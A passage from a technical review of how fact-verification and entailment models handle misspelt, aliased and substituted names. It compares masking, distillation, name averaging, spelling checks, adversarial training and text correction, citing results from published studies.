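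The six metrics failed in different ways. QuestEval, which checks summaries by asking and answering questions, did not score corrected summaries meaningfully higher. SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck responded to corrections, but their scores also rose sharply when the researchers appended a true but irrelevant sentence to an inaccurate summary, often by as much as they did after real corrections. GPT-4o-mini, when directly instructed to score factual consistency, was the most reliable.

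Models fail both tests in these experiments, but the results differ on which test is harder. Thorne and Vlachos found larger losses from negation for most systems, but their method favours that result in several ways. In Aarnes and Setty's results, the harder test depends on the model. Since training on one kind of edit can reduce errors on one test and increase them on the other, the relative difficulty of the tests may depend more on a model's training than on the edits themselves.

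### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of surface and semantic edits uses the same claims and the same verifier for both. The tester should keep only claims that the verifier judges correctly before the edit, or report its accuracy on the unedited claims. Otherwise, a verifier's general preference for one verdict can look like sensitivity to an edit, as with GPT-5.4 Pro. If the tester tries several edited versions of each claim, both types of edit should get the same number of attempts.

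The surface and semantic edits should also be the same size and have the same effect on lexical overlap. This is easier with names than with most words, because testers can often find a respelling and a substitution that change the original by the same amount.

| Name in the evidence | Name in the claim, same person | Name in the claim, different person |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Novak | Maria Novka | Maria Kovac |
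| Pelé | Edson Arantes do Nascimento | Manuel Francisco dos Santos |

"Novka" and "Kovac" each differ from "Novak" in two letters and reduce the overlap equally, so a verifier that measured only overlap or letter changes would treat them alike. The second row makes the same comparison for an alias, since Manuel Francisco dos Santos was the full name of Garrincha, another Brazilian footballer. Alias pairs test whether the verifier can match a name to the right person, so the tester should report them separately from the spelling pairs.

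Larger edits are more likely to change the meaning unintentionally. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, had several language models rephrase questions and used another model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same. Qwen3 8B made only small changes and kept the meaning 98.7% of the time, while Qwen2.5 3B varied the wording much more and kept it 64.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 varied the wording nearly as much as Qwen2.5 3B but kept the meaning 96.4% of the time, so using a better model to rephrase can reduce the problem.

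People should check the labels, because a model used for this may remove the most difficult items. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of language models as judges, describes this problem with a model that checked whether edited sentences claimed more than the originals. The model detected only 24.1% of the edits that widened a claim's scope and 8.8% of those that strengthened its wording. An earlier version of the study kept only the edits that the model detected, which excluded all 12 strength edits that the researchers had verified. Filtering entity substitutions in this way would leave mainly the wrong names that a model can already detect.

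The same risk applies to surface edits. Arakelyan and colleagues kept only rephrasings that the tested model classified as equivalent to the original, so their test leaves out the ones the model was most likely to get wrong. Their human check confirms that the remaining rephrasings were good, but it can't show how many good ones the filter removed.

Finally, the tester should report both error rates and say which wrong verdicts the verifier gave. The useful verifier in the worked example rejected 10% of the claims with misspelt names and accepted 20% of those with wrong names. With 100 claims of each kind, the margins of error are about 6 and 8 percentage points, so comparing similar verifiers would take many more claims.

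None of the experiments made both surface and semantic edits to names. The separate results on misspelt words and changed names can't be compared directly, because the BERT models in those tests were trained on different data.

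## Which methods make a verifier less sensitive to names and spelling?

Developers can replace names with labels, average a model's answers over several names, train the model on misspelt text, or correct the spelling before giving the text to the model. Each method reduces some errors, but almost none of the experiments checked whether the model still detected a wrong name afterwards. The exception is a method that Mitra and colleagues designed to make models more sensitive to wrong names.

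### Replacing names with labels

Delexicalisation replaces each name with a label for its type, such as "person", before the model reads the text. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019) tried it in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* because models trained on one fact-checking dataset did badly on another. A model can learn to rely on a phrase that usually appears with one verdict, but this won't help it with other data. For example, 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same verdict.

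To find out which words the model relied on, the researchers trained one DecAtt model on FEVER and another on the Fake News Challenge (FNC) dataset, which pairs headlines with news articles and labels each pair agree, disagree, discuss or unrelated. They tested both models on FEVER claims and examined those that only the FEVER-trained model got right. An attention weight sets how much a word counts in the model's comparison. The researchers looked for evidence words that had one of the three highest attention weights in the FNC-trained model but not in the FEVER-trained one. Most of these words were nouns, and 43.10% of the noun phrases were named entities.

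This is limited evidence of reliance on names. The analysis covers only errors on an unfamiliar dataset, and the paper does not report how often nouns appear in the evidence text overall. A high attention weight also does not prove that changing the word would change the verdict.

Suntwal and colleagues then compared several ways of masking the text. Plain labels replace every person's name with the same label. Overlap-aware labels also mark which names the claim and evidence share. A person in the claim becomes "person-c1" and keeps that label in the evidence, while a person who appears only in the evidence becomes "person-e1". The last version also replaces many ordinary words with broad categories such as "motion". The table shows DecAtt's accuracy in percent. The score for original text in the last column comes from a follow-up study, *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language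 Inference Datasets* (Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues, 2020).

| Text given to DecAtt | Trained and tested on FEVER | Trained on FEVER, tested on FNC | Trained on FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 83.43 | 48.86 | 41.16 |
| Names deleted | 75.34 | 40.23 | 33.33 |
| Plain labels | 76.23 | 46.27 | 35.72 |
| Overlap-aware labels | 82.31 | 53.59 | 46.47 |
| Overlap-aware labels, ordinary words masked too | 75.26 | 46.71 | 51.77 |

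Hiding names behind plain labels lowered accuracy in all three tests. Overlap-aware labels, which also mark shared names, raised accuracy by about five points on the unfamiliar dataset and lowered it by only 1.1 points on FEVER. The benefit therefore came from marking the shared names.

The gain on FNC is hard to interpret because about 73% of that dataset's items are "unrelated". If the figures are plain accuracies, always answering "unrelated" would score higher than every result in the middle column. The paper's table labels them as accuracies, but its text gives the gain in "FNC score", the competition's official measure. The results in the last column are easier to trust.

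### What the labels do to the Novak claims

Overlap-aware labels have a predictable effect on each edit to a name. In the table, the labelled claim is always "person-c1 taught person-c2", and only the labelled evidence changes.

| Edit | Evidence after labelling | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | person-c1 taught person-c2 in location-e1 | Supported |
| Joint renaming (Okafor) | person-c1 taught person-c2 in location-e1 | Supported |
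| Respelling (Novka) | person-e1 taught person-c2 in location-e1 | Supported |
| Entity substitution (Huber) | person-e1 taught person-c2 in location-e1 | Not enough information |
| Role swap | person-c2 taught person-c1 in location-e1 | Not enough information |

Overlap-aware labels replace names with placeholders, using the same placeholder when a name appears in both the claim and the evidence. Changing a name in both texts cannot change the verdict, because the model receives exactly the same input as before. The labels still show wrong names and role swaps. But they make respelling harder to handle, because a misspelt name and a wrong name produce identical input and the model has to get one of them wrong.

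Plain labels are worse because they turn all five claims into "person taught person" and all five pieces of evidence into "person taught person in location", so the model cannot detect a wrong name or a role swap. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which concerns evasive answers by politicians, gives a similar example. With plain labels, "John said that Mary Johnson was responsible" no longer shows whether the speaker is blaming himself or someone else. The low FEVER score for plain labels fits this explanation, since some of FEVER's false claims name the wrong entity, but Suntwal and colleagues did not score those claims separately.

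The labels also depend on the program that finds and matches the names. In one of the researchers' examples, the program labelled "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the two did not get a shared label. A looser rule can match shortened names, but it may also match the wrong people. For example, it may match "Maria Novak" in the claim to "Novak" in the evidence when the evidence is about a relative.

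Panenghat and colleagues looked at individual verdicts on FNC, including one on the claim that Trump fired Comey over his handling of Clinton's emails. Of the items that mentioned Clinton, 63.15% had the label "agree". The model trained on original text wrongly answered "agree", while the model trained on masked text correctly answered "disagree".

But a model could learn to favour "agree" whenever a claim names a person, because 62.39% of the uses of the label "person-c1" in the training data came with that verdict, compared with 55.05% of all items. Masking also lowered ESIM's accuracy on MultiNLI from 68.84% to 68.14%, although it raised DecAtt's from 60.95% to 64.52%.

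### Keeping some of the knowledge that masking removes

Masking names can remove useful information. For example, a verifier can't use the fact that Graz is in Austria if it receives only labels for two different locations.

Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu (2021), in *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification*, respond to this objection by training two BERT models together. The teacher reads the original text and the student reads the masked text. Both learn from the correct verdicts, and an extra penalty applies when their scores for the verdicts differ:

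total loss = student's error on masked text + teacher's error on original text + squared difference between their scores

The penalty pushes the student towards answers that the teacher can produce because its input includes the names. After training, developers keep only the student, so running it takes no more computation than running a single BERT model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The labels are overlap-aware and use more detailed types than those of Suntwal and colleagues.

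| Model | Trained and tested on FEVER | Trained on FEVER, tested on FNC | Trained on FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, original text | 94.15 | 68.93 | 73.21 |
| BERT, masked text | 91.97 | 54.27 | 62.99 |
| Student with teacher | 89.42 | 73.14 | 74.58 |

Masking alone lowered BERT's score on the unfamiliar dataset by 10 to 15 points, although overlap-aware labels had helped DecAtt. BERT may have done worse because it had learned a lot about real names from its earlier training text and nothing about invented labels. Adding the teacher more than made up for the loss. However, 73.14% on FNC is about what a model would score by always answering "unrelated", the gain in the other direction is only 1.4 points, and accuracy on FEVER itself fell by 4.7 points.

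(The paper also lists scores for BERT with the older labels, but they are identical to the DecAtt scores of Suntwal and colleagues. They almost certainly come from DecAtt and can't show that more detailed types work better.)

The student put less weight on names. In the part of the model that Mithun and colleagues inspected, names received 15.60% of the attention when BERT read original text, while name labels received 7.44% in the student. The researchers did not test whether the student could detect wrong names, and they acknowledge that the teacher may help simply by averaging out the two models' errors.

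Developers who use a large language model through a prompt usually can't retrain it to understand the labels. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how GPT-4o mini responded to placeholders without such retraining. One question asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, with "Europe" masked, and the model answered with an invented placeholder for a country name. In another case, masking removed all but one of the answer options, so the model's wrong answer became right. The effects varied so much between questions that developers would have to test masking on their own task.

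### Averaging over several names

Instead of hiding a name, a developer can try others and combine the answers. *What's in a Name?* introduces a method of this kind called RESEMBLE, which needs no retraining:

1. Choose a few "canonical" names on which the model does well. For company names, the researchers used Microsoft, Nasdaq and IBM.
2. Use a tagger to find the names in a new input, and make a copy of the input for each canonical name.
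3. Run the model on the original and on every copy.
4. Combine the probabilities, giving the copies less influence if the tagger is unsure that it has found a name.

For an input x with m renamed copies, the combined probability of an answer y is proportional to

(1 − c) × P(y | x) + c × [P(y | x) × P(y | x₁) × … × P(y | xₘ)]^(1/(m+1))

where c is the tagger's confidence. Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 40% with the original name and 90% with a canonical one, and the only other possible answer is "not supported". If c is 0.9, the combined probability of "supported" is about 67%, so the answer changes. (The full method first makes the model's original probabilities less extreme, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.)

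On the paraphrase task with company names, the method raised BERT's F1 from 79.90 to 82.71 on the least favourable names but lowered it from 90.03 to 86.91 on the most favourable ones. One canonical name worked about as well as three, so the method needs only one extra run of the model.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the least favourable names by testing BERT without RESEMBLE and did not search again for names that would mislead the combined system. RESEMBLE made BERT's answers depend less on the name but did not make them more accurate on average. With randomly chosen names, average F1 was 85.53 without RESEMBLE and 85.48 with it.

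The study did not test wrong names, and a careless implementation of the method could hide them. If the evidence names Novak and the claim names Huber, replacing both with the same canonical name would make the claim appear true. Each person therefore needs a different canonical name. But a program that compares exact spellings will treat the misspelling "Novka" as another person and assign it a new name, which turns a small typo into a complete mismatch.

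*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, by Liu and colleagues, tests an entailment with several sets of names to reduce attestation bias. Suppose the question is whether one company buying another entails that the buyer owns the company it bought. The method first prompts the model for the types of thing the names refer to, then for other names that make the premise true, as in "Facebook bought Instagram". Finally, the model scores whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, such as "Facebook owns Instagram", and the method averages the scores.

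The method makes use of the model's bias toward answering from memory. If the new premise is true according to the model, and it entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis should also be true, so a model that answers from memory will tend to give the right answer. A hypothesis may also be true without following from the premise, so the method uses about ten examples instead of one.

On the Levy/Holt pairs, GPT-3.5's score rose from 23.85 to 35.52 and Llama 3 70B's rose from 36.66 to 50.89, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The gain came from pairs where the model's memory conflicts with the right answer. Llama 3's score on those pairs rose from about zero to 23.83, but it fell from 81.08 to 69.59 on pairs where memory agrees with the right answer.

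Each judgement takes around ten model queries, plus those that produce the examples. Liu and colleagues also report that the method strengthens the models' bias towards common predicates. The method would be hard to apply to several sentences of evidence, since the model would have to invent a set of related facts. It also assumes that both texts mention the same two entities, so it can't detect a wrong name. A separate step would have to match the names first.

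### Comparing names as strings

DecAtt and ESIM confuse "John" with "Peter" partly because the two names have similar vectors. Mitra and colleagues therefore added a check of whether two words are spelled the same. For each word in the premise and each word in the hypothesis, the new matching score is

e′ = λe + (1 − λ)s

Here e is the original score, based on the similarity of the two words' vectors. The second score, s, is a fixed positive number if the words are identical and zero otherwise. The model learns the weight λ, between 0 and 1, from the types of the two words (name, number, date or other), so it can rely on spelling for names and on vectors for ordinary words, where "man" and "person" should still match.

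After training on SNLI and the changed-name pairs, ESIM's accuracy on changed names was 92.61% with this check and 51.96% without it. DecAtt's accuracy was 96.14% with it and 88.43% without it. Accuracy on SNLI changed by less than 0.3 points.

The new formula did not work without suitable training data. When the models were trained only on SNLI, which provides little training signal for using the spelling check, the formula left ESIM's score at about 33% and lowered DecAtt's from 59.34% to 46.48%.

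The check gives no credit for near matches, so "Novka" and "Huber" both get a spelling score of zero against "Novak". A model that relies heavily on spelling may therefore reject typos and aliases as well as wrong names. Mitra and colleagues did not test misspelt names. The method also needs taggers to identify the types, and it fits models that compare whole words. Shrivastava left improving BERT's handling of names to future work.

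### Training on misspelt claims

In adversarial training, developers add edited copies of the training claims and keep the original labels. Mamta and Cocarascu trained BERT this way on the FEVER edits that had caused the most errors. Accuracy on unedited claims stayed between 93% and 94%. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, so lower figures are better.

| Edit to the claim | Choice of new characters or words | Before training | After training |
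|---|---|---:|---:|
| Digits or symbols for letters, 25% | Fixed dictionary | 45.03 | 15.10 |
| Digits or symbols for letters, 50% | Fixed dictionary | 48.24 | 17.08 |
| Phonetic spelling, 50% | Fixed dictionary | 28.48 | 16.35 |
| Look-alike characters, 50% | Fixed dictionary | 24.61 | 18.95 |
| Swapped characters | Random | 23.47 | 23.56 |
| Repeated character | Random | 19.63 | 18.74 |
| Inserted character | Random | 19.77 | 18.99 |
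| Deleted character | Random | 19.73 | 19.01 |

Adversarial training helped with every edit that draws on a fixed dictionary and hardly at all with random edits. The paper does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a model can learn that "3" stands for "e" and apply this to any word. Random swaps follow no such rule, and the tokeniser may split each misspelling differently. If so, adversarial training will help little with typos such as "Novka". The gains may also not carry over to replacements outside the dictionaries, because the training and test claims used the same dictionaries.

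For Mistral 7B, Mamta and Cocarascu put six original and six edited examples in the prompt instead. Accuracy on claims with digits at the 25% setting rose from 51.72% to 64.18%, and on swapped characters from 74.63% to 76.34%. But accuracy on claims with an inserted character fell from 78.47% to 74.25%, even though the examples included that edit. Mamta and Cocarascu suggest that the edited examples add noise to the prompt.

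None of these tests included wrong names. Every edited training claim kept its label, so the model learned only to ignore differences. When Chen, Ji and Evans trained NLI models on synonyms alone, the models missed more antonyms. The same could happen with names unless the training data also includes claims with wrong names, labeled with the correct new verdict. Aarnes and Setty did something similar with numbers, training their verifier on both harmless and harmful changes.

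### Correcting the text before the model reads it

Another option is to undo the changes before the text reaches the tokeniser. To repair the errors that emoji and slang cause in NLI models, Aluguvelly combined this with extra training on edited copies of the training pairs. The correction program turns emoji back into words, expands informal spellings and deletes expressions such as "no cap". The table shows ELECTRA's accuracy on SNLI in percent, and the last column combines emoji, added slang expressions and informal spellings.

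| Repair | Emoji | Added slang | All edits combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| Extra training | 84.67 | 89.44 | 84.50 |
| Correction | 88.71 | 82.36 | 84.43 |
| Both | 88.96 | 89.26 | 88.93 |

Correction works better than extra training for emoji, because training can't restore a word that the tokeniser has discarded. Extra training works better for slang, which the model can learn to ignore. With both methods, accuracy on the combined edits was almost as high as on unedited text (89.24%).

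The program reportedly removes every added slang expression, which should restore the original sentence and an accuracy of about 89%, but the table shows only 82.36%. The program may not fully restore the sentences, so these figures could understate how much correction can help with slang.

The extra training adds about 50% more steps. It also made the larger RoBERTa model collapse to random guessing until Aluguvelly raised the learning rate more gradually at the start.

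The emoji results are a best case, because the correction program reverses the same list of replacements that created the test. Even so, it recovers the original word only 73% of the time. One emoji can stand for "man", "boy" or "guy", and the program always turns it into "man". If the premise mentioned a man and the hypothesis a boy, the corrected sentences would wrongly match.

Spelling correctors and fuzzy name matchers, which treat similarly spelled names as the same, can mistake one person for another. Suppose the evidence names Maria Novak, and a matcher changes any similar surname in the claim to "Novak". In the table, swapping two neighbouring letters counts as one edit.

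| Surname in the claim | Person meant | Edits from "Novak" | Limit of one edit | Limit of two edits |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Novka | Maria Novak | 1 | Corrected | Corrected |
| Nvoka | Maria Novak | 2 | Typo remains | Corrected |
| Nowak | Someone else | 1 | Wrongly changed to Novak | Wrongly changed to Novak |
| Kovac | Someone else | 2 | Left alone | Wrongly changed to Novak |
| Huber | Someone else | 5 | Left alone | Left alone |

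With either limit, the program gets some names wrong, and a wrong change is worse than a missed typo. If the program changes "Maria Nowak taught Jana Weiss" to "Maria Novak taught Jana Weiss", even a perfect verifier will answer "supported", because it never receives the name that was in the claim.

Comparing embeddings instead of letters does not avoid the problem. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) measured how strongly search systems based on embeddings favour a passage by the author named in the query over one by someone else. When the other author's name differed by only a few letters, this preference shrank by 64–76%.

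Entity linking can help with aliases by looking up each name in a knowledge base such as Wikidata and using the surrounding text to choose among the entries. If "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" and "Pelé" link to the same entry, the verifier can treat them as one person. But a linker that always picks the closest entry can match Kovac to Novak, so it needs the option of returning no match. The knowledge base will also have no entry for many private individuals.

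A limited search found no test of spelling correction, fuzzy matching or entity linking as a way to fix this problem in an entailment-based verifier. A cautious system could keep the original name alongside the corrected one and run the verifier on both. If the verdicts differ, it could report that the evidence supports the claim only if "Novka" means Novak, and let a person decide whether it does.
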